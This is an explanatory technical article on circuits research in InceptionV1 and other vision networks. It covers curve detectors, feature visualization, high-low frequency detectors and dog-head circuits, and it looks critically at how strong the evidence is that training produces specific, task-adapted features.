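# Feature specificity in trained vision networks: what the circuits research shows about learned representations

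## What is being claimed about units and layers

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "Siberian husky". For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional neural network. Engineers choose the layout of such a network, but an automatic training procedure sets the millions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it tells a husky from a fire engine. Researchers who have examined trained networks piece by piece report that many of the pieces each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, a floppy ear, or the head of a dog. If they are right, this is evidence about what training does, and in particular about whether it gives the later stages of a network a description of the image that suits the task better than a random one would. The strength of that evidence depends on what "random"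 and "suits" mean, and researchers use both terms in several senses.

### From pixels to a label

The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the products, then shifts the filter along and does it again. Broderick, in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of MIT lecture slides, works this through on a single row of ten pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black:

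0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0

The filter is (−1, 1, −1). Applied to the first three pixels, it gives 0·(−1) + 0·1 + 1·(−1) = −1, and sliding it along the whole row gives −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. A step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The only positive output is at the white pixel with black on both sides, so the filter followed by ReLU detects lone bright pixels.

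Broderick's slides then introduce a bias, a constant that the network adds to every sum. With a bias of +1, the output after ReLU becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1. The lone pixel still produces the highest output, but the filter now also responds to both ends of the white run and to a stretch of plain black. Someone who looked only at the strongest response could not tell the filter with the bias from the one without it.

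A unit, also called a neuron or a channel, is one filter with its bias and ReLU, applied at every position. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image or patch. Units that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A filter in the second layer therefore weighs the activations of first-layer units instead of pixels, and can combine several edges into a corner. Each further layer also tends to widen the receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect a unit's activation at one position. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. At the end, the network computes one weighted sum per class, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities.

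The weights begin as random numbers. The training program runs labelled images through the network and scores the result with a loss L, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. It then calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves w a little in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this process many times. The loss contains no term for detecting curves or ears. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stress how odd their finding is, given that the network had no explicit incentive to form meaningful units and was trained only to sort pictures into categories far removed from curves.

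### InceptionV1 and the names of its units

Much of the close work on single units concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It won that year's ImageNet challenge, which used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The challenge ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The winning entry had an error of 6.67%, but it combined predictions from seven copies of the network and 144 crops of each image. One copy with one crop had an error of 10.07%, which is the more relevant figure for studies of a single network.

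InceptionV1 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine blocks called Inception modules, each of which runs small and large filters in parallel branches and stacks their outputs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, treat each module as one layer and name them mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b, or 3a, 3b, 4a for short. A unit's name is its layer's short name plus its number, so 3b:379 is unit 379 of mixed3b.

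That layer has 480 units on a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so 3b:379 produces 784 activations for a single image. Some authors count each position as a separate neuron. For instance, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a "neuron" at one position from the "channel" that covers all of them. Mixed3b has 480 neurons if each channel counts as one, and 376,320 if each position in each channel does. Distill, the online journal that published much of this research, puts the whole network at around 10,000 neurons, counting by channel.

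Carter and colleagues compared layers by collecting activations from a million images, averaging similar ones, and generating pictures that would produce those averages. In mixed3b, the pictures show textures and simple patterns. In mixed4c, a later layer, they show features that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. In mixed5b, later still, they come close to the output classes. For example, sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both count towards the class "sandbar", but appear fused in mixed5b. These are averages over combinations of units, so they describe layers and don't show what any one unit does.

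Szegedy and colleagues trained the network with two small extra classifiers attached to its middle layers, at mixed4a and mixed4d, and added their losses to the main loss with a weight of 0.3. The training signal from the labels therefore reached the middle layers through these classifiers as well as through all the layers above. Findings about how task-related the middle layers are may not fully apply to networks trained without extra classifiers.

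Researchers still study InceptionV1, although it is small and old by present standards. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined how its parallel branches come to handle different kinds of features.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The essay that set the terms for this work appeared in March 2020. In it Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, a group then at OpenAI, made three claims about neural networks:

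1. Features are the basic parts of a network. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, and corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in one layer. Often a single unit is enough.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

"Zoom In" calls these claims "deliberately speculative". It compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The first two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong. "Zoom In" also offers its claims partly as advice about how to study networks, and advice is harder to refute than a statement of fact.

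They supported the claim about features with a few worked examples and their impression, after what they describe as thousands of hours with individual units, that the typical unit or direction is understandable. The examples included curve detectors, units that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and a unit that detects dogs' heads at any angle. They also gave a counterexample, unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed such mixtures to superposition, the spreading of features over many units to save space. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), a survey of the 1,056 units in the first five layers, the same group conceded that many units in mixed3b have no simple description. Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to much else.

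The claim about recurrence had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several networks, among them AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner) and models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. A later test outside vision gives some reason for caution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) covers small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Each group allows several solutions, and training runs differed in which solutions the networks learned and how many. If that holds for vision too, findings from InceptionV1 partly reflect that particular network rather than vision networks in general.

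Olah and colleagues wrote that many researchers took the existence of meaningful units as almost trivial, while many others were deeply sceptical. Some sceptics held that networks respond mainly to texture, local structure or patterns people cannot perceive. Others held that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread the units they thought they understood.

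These doubts concern different questions. A unit that responds to dog fur and not to dogs is still specific to a feature, so the argument about texture is about which features networks pick up, not whether they pick up any. The doubt about importance could be right even if every reported curve detector is real, and settling it requires experiments that interfere with the network. Misreading is the most difficult problem for anyone who works from photographs, because most pictures of dogs contain fur, and a fur unit and a dog unit will respond to many of the same ones. Olah and colleagues complained that people often lack the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that correlates with the object.

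### What "better adapted than random" can mean

The claim being tested is that training gives a network's later layers representations that suit the task better than random ones. A layer's representation is all of its activations together. Feature specificity is the degree to which a unit responds to one describable feature and little else. It is only indirect evidence for the claim, because a unit can be specific to something irrelevant to the task, and a layer can serve the task well without any specific units.

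"Random" may refer to an untrained network, one with the same layout whose weights still have their starting values. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one isolates what training added, and the untrained network can be a stronger baseline than one might expect. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier (one weighted sum per class) fitted to 4,096 outputs of untrained networks labelled 10.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 3.4% for the same kind of classifier on raw pixels and 0.1% for guessing. Yet in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), performance on ImageNet dropped to near chance when the first three or more layers kept untrained weights. Untrained layers evidently preserve some useful information, but how much depends heavily on the set-up.

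A random direction is a randomly chosen combination of units in a trained layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that such directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single units do. Of the two earlier teams they cite, one found no difference and the other found single units interpretable more often. The comparison bears on whether single units are the right thing to examine. It doesn't test the effect of training, because the random directions are also made of trained units.

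Theorists use the word "feature" in another sense. In a fixed-feature theory, training changes the network's output, but what the hidden units compute stays almost as random as it was at the start. *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations* (2019) calls this the "kernel view" and argues against it.

A layer is data-adapted if the statistics of the training images have shaped it, and task-adapted if the labels have. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) separated the two by assigning the training labels at random, so that they carried no information about the images. They proved, for an idealised kind of input, that the first-layer filters still come to vary along the same principal directions as the data, and they measured close alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10,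 a set of small photographs. One network trained on 20,000 randomly labelled images went on to learn 25,000 new images with real labels faster than a fresh network did, even after the team corrected for the size of the weights. With other settings it learned more slowly, which they traced to later layers that had specialised on the random labels. Orderly structure in a first layer is therefore weak evidence of adaptation to the task, and it is better to look for such evidence in later layers.

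To tell whether a network represents a property, researchers may ask whether a simple classifier can read it from a layer, whether single units respond to it, or whether the network uses it to reach its answer. These tests can give different results. For example, suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and an image may contain a floppy ear (e = 1, otherwise 0) and a wheel (w = 1, otherwise 0). A computes e + w, and B computes e + 2w.

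| Image contains | A | B | 2A − B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ear only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wheel only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that computes 2A − B reads out the ear perfectly. But neither unit is specific to ears, since both also respond to wheels. If the next layer computes only B − A, as a score for "car", the ear cancels and the network never uses it. For floppy ears, this layer then passes the readout test but fails the tests of whether a unit is specific to the feature and whether the network uses it.

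In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, with the three properties varying independently. Even before training, a linear readout recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Training on one property made it easier to read out, unless the readout was already perfect. The other properties became harder to read out but stayed above chance, so a network trained on shape still carries information about colour, even though colour doesn't help it classify shape. Adaptation to the task therefore shows in how readout accuracy changes from the untrained network, rising for the property being classified and falling for the others.

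## How one family of units was shown to detect curves

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten curve detectors in mixed3b within a week, but the work took months. They chose curves because a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, and hardly anyone doubts that networks detect edges. A computer can also draw as many curves as an experiment needs, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that a researcher can trace a unit's inputs back to the pixels. If sceptics would accept any unit beyond the first layer or two as a real detector, it should be a curve detector.

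The team split the statement "this unit detects curves" into four claims, since any one of them could fail while the others held:

1. Causality: the unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to appear with them, such as clock faces.
2. Generality: it responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
3. Purity: it has no meaningful second function. Unit 4e:55, with its cats and cars, would fail here.
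4. Family: the ten units together cover every orientation.

### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualization is a procedure for producing an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It resembles training with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Write a(x, y, z) for the activation of unit z at position (x, y). Starting from random noise, the program looks for the image that maximizes

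Σ a(x, y, z), summed over all positions (x, y),

or, to study a single position, a(x, y, z) alone. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises this quantity.

Without further constraints, the result is fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but is unrecognizable to a person. *Feature Visualization* describes the usual remedies. The program can penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or it can randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. Heavier constraints give more natural pictures, but make it harder to tell which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the constraint.

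A single image may also show only one of several things that excite a unit. The program can therefore make a batch of images together and add a diversity term, which rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a matrix G, with one entry for every pair of units i and j in the layer:

G(i, j) = Σ a(x, y, i) · a(x, y, j), summed over all positions (x, y).

An entry is large when both units are active in the same places, so G is roughly a summary of the image's texture. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of images. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two matrices are proportional. The program maximizes this term along with the activations. Adding the diversity term can completely change how we interpret a unit. A single visualization of 4a:143 suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. With the diversity term, some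 of the images had no eyes, but they all had fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

Cammarata and colleagues optimized images to activate the curve detectors, and every image showed curves, with or without the diversity term. They took this as evidence for purity and above all for causality. A photograph of a clock contains many things besides curves that could make a unit respond, whereas a pixel in an optimized image moves away from noise only because the change makes the unit respond more.

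In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues give reasons to be wary of that argument. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes optimized images from photographs and routes the two differently. With it, a unit can still respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization shows a doughnut. Scrambling the visualizations of the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The curve detectors had not been altered, so the researchers' experiment on the unaltered network matters more here. They made visualizations for the last-layer units, which stand for one class each, and compared the activations these images caused in all the earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. On a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0,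 the visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use feature visualization to come up with hypotheses, not to confirm them, and should always combine it with other methods.

They tested class units at the far end of the network, so their result may not apply to curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels. Still, it limits what the causal argument can establish. The visualizations show that a curve is enough to excite the unit, but not whether photographs excite it in the same way. They also cover only the unit's strongest activations. Cammarata and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that a unit could respond very strongly to curves and weakly to a whole class of other things.

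### What 3b:379 responds to in photographs

The researchers examined the rest of the activation range using dataset examples, real images sorted by how strongly they activate a unit. Some of this work required sorting images by hand, so they did it for one unit, 3b:379.

Unit 3b:379's pre-activation, the weighted sum before ReLU, averages about −200 across ImageNet, and its activation is above zero in only 11% of cases. Among those, the frequency drops exponentially as the activation rises. The team sampled images from the whole range, including negative values. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weak ones came from curves that were too flat, at slightly the wrong angle or otherwise defective. Values around zero came mostly from straight lines and images with no arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came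 from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's best orientation. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the unit responds to some object that happens to be round, because there is no obvious reason why curves facing the wrong way should suppress a clock detector most strongly.

Many of the images that activated the units most strongly showed clocks, which raised a real concern that the units were detecting clocks rather than curves. A unit's pre-activation is nearly a weighted sum of activations in mixed3a, the layer before, although Olah and colleagues note that treating it as one ignores a ReLU inside the branch. Multiplying each mixed3a activation by its weight therefore gives that mixed3a unit's contribution to the response. Cammarata and colleagues used feature visualization to draw images that would excite the mixed3a units in proportion to the size of their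 contributions. The drawings traced the curves in the photographs.

For a more systematic check, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, 100 units wide, and there were four labels:

- Curve: a curve close to the unit's orientation, running across most of the image.
- Imperfect curve: similar, but with at least one significant defect.
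- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees off.

The labels matched the activations well, but many images that activated the unit were labelled "unrelated". The team attributed this to subtle curves that the labeller had missed. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. Drawings of what contributed to the unit's activation did show curves in many of these images. The team wrote that 3b:379 seems to be a superhuman curve detector in such cases.

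That answer may be right, but if every disagreement between the labeller and the unit counts as the labeller's mistake, the labels can't provide evidence against the claim. The only labeller was also an author who knew the hypothesis, and hiding the activations removes only part of that problem. The drawings aren't an independent check either. Several of the mixed3a units that feed 3b:379 themselves detect lines and simpler curves, so a picture built from whatever excites them will tend to contain curved strokes. Labels from several people with no stake in the result would have been stronger evidence.

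### Counting activations or weighing them

Strong activations made up a far larger share of the labelled sample than of ImageNet. When the team reweighted the labels to match how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, the strong activations became too rare to see on the chart, and most of the images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. A sceptic could reasonably ask why rare strong responses should define what a unit does.

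Cammarata and colleagues replied that frequency is the wrong measure. They proposed weighting each activation value v by its size, as v · p(v), where p(v) is how often the value occurs. Added up over all values, this gives the unit's average activation, also called its expected value, so v · p(v) is the contribution of that value to the average. Here is an invented unit that, like 3b:379, fires for 11% of image patches:

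| Activation | Patches out of 1,000 | Activation × patches | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 400 | 9 | 3,600 | 36% |
| 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 | 14% |

The ten strongest patches make up 1% of all patches and 9% of those that make the unit fire, but they supply half of its total output. It makes sense to weight patches by activation because the next layer multiplies the unit's activation by a weight, so an activation of 400 has eight times the effect of an activation of 50, and a zero has none. If anything, this measure understates the effect of strong activations, because pooling favors them further.

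By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's expected value. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. The 55% share is modest for the best-studied unit in the network, especially since it includes imperfect curves, but it is much higher than frequency alone suggested.

Researchers can test whether a unit's output is a good stand-in for its influence by deleting the unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the units of ResNet-50, a deeper ImageNet network, to zero one at a time and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Strong activations mattered more than average, but most of the effect came from the other images. They ranked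 images by a unit's mean activation over all positions, so a photograph with one crisp curve and little else might rank low, and the figures don't translate directly to 3b:379. Unit 136 in the network's last block is a more troubling example for anyone who relies on top images, because it responds to snow and skiing when highly active and to dog-like animals at lower activations.

Images sampled across the whole range and the drawings of contributions showed no recurring second category for 3b:379, which is evidence against a second function of this kind. The hand labels alone don't rule one out, because any such category would have been labelled "unrelated". Olah and colleagues conclude that other stimuli may excite the curve detectors, but if so they are rare or have weaker effects.

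The team also did not report recall, the share of all matching curves for which the unit fires, because they argued that labelling errors would make it too unreliable. For example, if someone labelled 100,000 patches, 89,000 of which left the unit at zero, and wrongly saw a matching curve in 1% of those 89,000, the result would be 890 false misses. That could easily exceed the number of clear curves in the whole set. The reasoning is sound, but without recall, the photographs give only weak evidence that the unit responds strongly whenever a curve is present, compared with the good evidence that a strong response means a curve.

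### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Drawn curves partly fill that gap, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in each picture. The team borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where researchers have long recorded how animals' neurons respond to artificial shapes. The team rendered curves at every orientation and many degrees of curvature, and plotted each unit's response as a heat map.

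The strongest responses to these simple drawings were up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on ImageNet, and they came from curves with about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's feature visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The region of strong response on the map was roughly triangular, because tighter curves excited the unit over a wider range of orientations. This makes sense geometrically, since a tighter arc turns through more directions, and a full circle contains all of them.

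Nearly straight edges also produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. To test whether the units respond to any shape with an edge at the preferred orientation, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. Each unit responded moderately when either line matched the tangent of its curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to the curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the peak response rose with every stage. Straight edges and corners therefore excite a unit to the extent that they resemble its curve. This favors the claim that the units detect only curves over the alternative that they are separately sensitive to edges.

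The heat maps also contained thin wisps, where a barely visible change in a drawing changed the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues called the units fragile, reported that the same problem appears as early as the second layer, and expected that someone who could alter every pixel would find much worse cases. This limits the units' generality, since they respond to a broad range of curves but not reliably to each curve within it.

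To test the claim about the family, the team took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them step by step and recorded all ten units. Each unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its best orientation, and as one stopped firing the next began. A graph of response against a single property of the stimulus is called a tuning curve. The result shows that the ten units respond to rotated versions of the same thing, which separate studies of each unit could not have established.

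None of these tests compares the curve detectors with a random baseline, such as an untrained copy of mixed3b or a random direction in the trained layer. Feature visualization would produce some image for those too. The experiments show what a trained unit responds to, but not how much of that is due to training.

### Ten units or one continuous feature

The tuning curves, plotted around a circle, have two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that some other units in the layer, which they called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two orientations and partly cover the gaps.

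*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) repeated the drawn-curve tests on directions instead of units. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a much larger set. Some of these features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded at orientations in the gaps between them. A double curve detector, 3b:359, split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double one, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. So the layer covers orientation more completely than its ten curve detectors do, but part of that coverage is spread over combinations of units.

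The more recent *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, questions whether counting curve features makes sense at all. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose basic element is a small block of directions instead of a single direction. One block was active for curves at every orientation, and as a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the activation inside the block traced a closed loop. Components of this loop that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The component that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve units respond again when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, as Cammarata and colleagues had seen in the two layers before mixed3b.

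On this account, each of the ten units covers part of a continuous range of curve orientations. The tuning results still hold, and the claim about the family becomes stronger. But there is less reason to treat a single unit as the natural thing to count, because the number of curve features in mixed3b would depend on how finely one divides the loop of orientations.

### A feature nobody was looking for

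People expect to find curve detectors in a vision system, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals, which makes it easier to mistake other units for them. This risk is lower for high-low frequency detectors, because nobody had predicted them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail (high frequency) on one side and smooth areas (low frequency) on the other.

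The tests were the same. Feature visualizations of unit 3a:136 made with the diversity term differed in other ways but always kept the contrast between fine and coarse patterns. The photographs that activated it most included a microphone's latticework and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, both sharp against a blurred background. The unit does not seem to detect only the edges of objects, because it also fired where no object ends, for the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen and for the text of a watermark. For the synthetic test, the team drew patterns with different frequencies on the two sides and varied their orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each unit responded within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees.

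Something similar has since been found in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons and trained a network to predict their responses. They then used the network to make twenty images per neuron, as different from one another as possible, each of which should drive the neuron to at least 85% of its predicted maximum. This is essentially feature visualization with a diversity term, but the researchers could also show the images to the same animals. On average, the neurons responded at 75% of the level that their single best image produced. For many neurons, part of the image had to hold a fixed pattern, while the rest could be any crop of a certain texture. In 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the textured part contained the higher frequencies. Ding and colleagues describe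 this as closely parallel to the high-low frequency detectors. Results from mice can't confirm what a unit in InceptionV1 does, but they make it less likely that the category is only a product of how people interpreted the units.

### Is 4b:409 a dog-head detector?

Features in later layers are harder to define. Even one layer after mixed3b, Cammarata and colleagues found a unit, 4a:406, that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded, oddly, at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers admitted that whether to call this a curve or a tilted circle in three dimensions was a judgement call.

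In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discusses unit 4b:409, which fires for photographs of dogs' heads. It could be a snout detector that takes in a large area, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Photographs alone can't separate these possibilities, but feature visualization, which optimizes an image to activate the unit, might. Adding eyes to the image wouldn't increase the activation of a snout detector, and the arrangement of parts wouldn't matter to a fur detector. The feature visualization of 4b:409 contains a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as on a head. Olah concludes that the unit responds to something more like a whole dog's head.

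This is a reasonable inference, but it relies on the method that Geirhos and colleagues trust least for confirming a hypothesis. The eyes are weaker evidence than they seem, because eyes misled researchers about 4a:143, and *Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term can cause unrelated eyes to appear. A more direct test would show the unit snouts without heads, patches of head fur, and heads with their parts rearranged. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles, which would test whether the response holds across poses. They concede that such methods take a lot of effort for high-level features. Two numbers describe a drawn curve well enough to test a unit on nearly every curve, but no comparable description exists for dogs' heads.

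The response evidence is most thorough for the curve detectors, which reveal the least about how the labels influenced the learned features, because curves are useful for almost any task that involves photographs. A dog-head unit has a more obvious use in predicting the labels, since about a hundred of ImageNet's categories are kinds of dog.

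## Reading the weights between units

In all the tests described so far, the experimenter changes the picture and records the unit's output. The weights provide separate evidence, because they determine how the unit computes that output from the previous layer. If 4b:409 detects whole dogs' heads, for example, the arrangement of the parts should matter, so the weights leading to the unit should depend on position.

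First-layer weights are easy to read. Each one multiplies a red, green or blue pixel value, so a filter's weights form a small colour picture. A weight deeper in the network multiplies the activation of another unit, and a weight of 0.8 between two numbered units can't be interpreted without knowing what both units respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reading a compiled program, where one must first work out what each stored value represents. It uses feature visualizations to show what each unit responds to, much as variable names would in a program.

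Let w(dx, dy, i, j) be the weight from unit i to a unit j in the next layer, at an offset of (dx, dy). With a(x, y, i) for activations as before, the pre-activation of unit j is

s(x, y, j) = b(j) + Σ w(dx, dy, i, j) · a(x + dx, y + dy, i), summed over all units i and offsets (dx, dy),

where b(j) is the bias. For the curve detectors in mixed3b, both offsets run from −2 to 2, so every input unit has a 5×5 grid of weights. Mixed3a has 256 units, which makes 6,400 weights for a single curve detector. Voss and colleagues generally start with the largest.

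Suppose a hypothetical later unit responds to wide arches. Its two inputs are unit A, which responds to small arches, and unit V, which responds to small upside-down arches. The weights from A are +2 at three places along a wide arch, the weights from V are −2 at the same places, and all other weights are zero. The bias is −4, and an active input unit outputs 1.

| Contents of the three places | From A | From V | Pre-activation | Activation |
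|---|---|---|---|---|
| three small arches | +6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| two small arches, one reversed curve | +4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| three reversed curves | 0 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

Reversed curves push the pre-activation well below its level for an empty patch. This inhibition would explain why reversed curves in photographs gave 3b:379 its most negative values.

### Curves built from smaller curves

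"Zoom In" shows much the same arrangement in InceptionV1. The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in mixed3a. When a small and a large curve detector have the same orientation, the strong positive weights between them form a curve in the 5×5 grid, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. When the orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that the small detector matches better.

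If one compares curve detectors with different orientations, the whole pattern of weights turns with the preferred angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as a case of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. If the ten curve detectors were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would simply shift their ten activations along by one place. The corresponding property of the weights is

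W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T replaces each unit, at its position, with its rotated counterpart. The weight then depends only on how the two units lie relative to each other. The real family has gaps, so it fits this equation only approximately.

High-low frequency detectors are a simpler case because their inputs have no orientation. Voss and colleagues reduced the inputs of six of these detectors to two combinations of units, one for fine detail and one for smoothness. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-detail combination on one side and from the smoothness combination on the other, and the angle of the dividing line differs between detectors.

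### Dog heads and cars

The dog-head circuit in "Zoom In" spans four layers. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one with units for heads facing left and the other with units for heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit those in the other. Units that respond to heads facing either way then combine the two. In a simplified form, with L and R for the evidence for each direction:

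left = ReLU(L − R), right = ReLU(R − L), head = left + right.

A head facing one way gives 1. Equal evidence for both directions gives 0, so Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR (one or the other but not both).

The weights also depend on position. Units for a head with a neck receive excitation from head units only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for the two pathways, so that the snouts meet at the same point. The separate left and right pathways suggest that a unit such as 4b:409 detects heads rather than fur, since a fur detector would not need them. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could instead have learned to detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any order. They add that some head parts also influence the later head detectors through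 more direct routes, so a jumble may still account for part of the response.

A unit in mixed4c responds to cars. In its grid of weights, the large positive weights at the top come from units for windows, and those at the bottom come from units for wheels. Voss and colleagues show this by making a feature visualization for each position in the grid, optimizing an image to excite the direction defined by all the weights at that position. These visualizations can fail when a position has weights from several unrelated features, because one image can't show them all. In the next layer, the network mixes the car feature into units that mostly respond to other things.

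Olah and colleagues present only diagrams as evidence for the dog-head and car circuits. They don't report what share of a head unit's activation comes through the left and right pathways, or how often the car unit responds to wheels above windows. The arrangement of the weights makes the proposed mechanisms plausible, but how much they contribute to the units' responses is unknown.

### Setting weights by hand and removing a unit

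If researchers understand how a circuit works, they should be able to build it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the main ideas they had read from InceptionV1's weights to build an artificial curve-detection network without training it. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The team then gave both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and they report that the artificial curve units approximate those in InceptionV1.

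This part of the evidence is a measurement, and the test was demanding because a wrong idea about any of the five layers could have spoiled the result. But the drawings vary only in the two properties that the designers set out to capture, so agreement on them doesn't show how the two networks would compare on photographs, where noise, texture and odd shapes also affect the natural units. The experiment establishes that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves. Because two different programs can give the same outputs, the claim that InceptionV1 detects curves the same way still depends on the pictures of its weights.

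The second test changed the trained network itself. According to Olah's slides, removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. If the circuit works as described, the deletion should cause this specific error, which a general loss of "dog-ness" would not. The result is promising, but Olah reports it in one line, without an error rate or a number of images, so the size of the effect is unknown. A full test would compare the network's classifications of each photograph and its mirror image before and after deleting the right-facing unit, the left-facing unit and an unrelated unit in turn. Each of the first two deletions should harm only the classification of animals facing that unit's direction. "Zoom In" promised a later article that would test the dog-head circuit by editing weights.

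### Could random weights look like this?

The weights in an untrained network are independent random draws, so some grids will look orderly by luck. Suppose a curve passes through seven cells of a 5×5 grid, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that all seven are positive is 1/128. There are 122,880 pairs of units between a layer of 256 and a layer of 480, so about 960 pairs would show this pattern by chance. A single orderly grid picked from a trained network is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the pattern.

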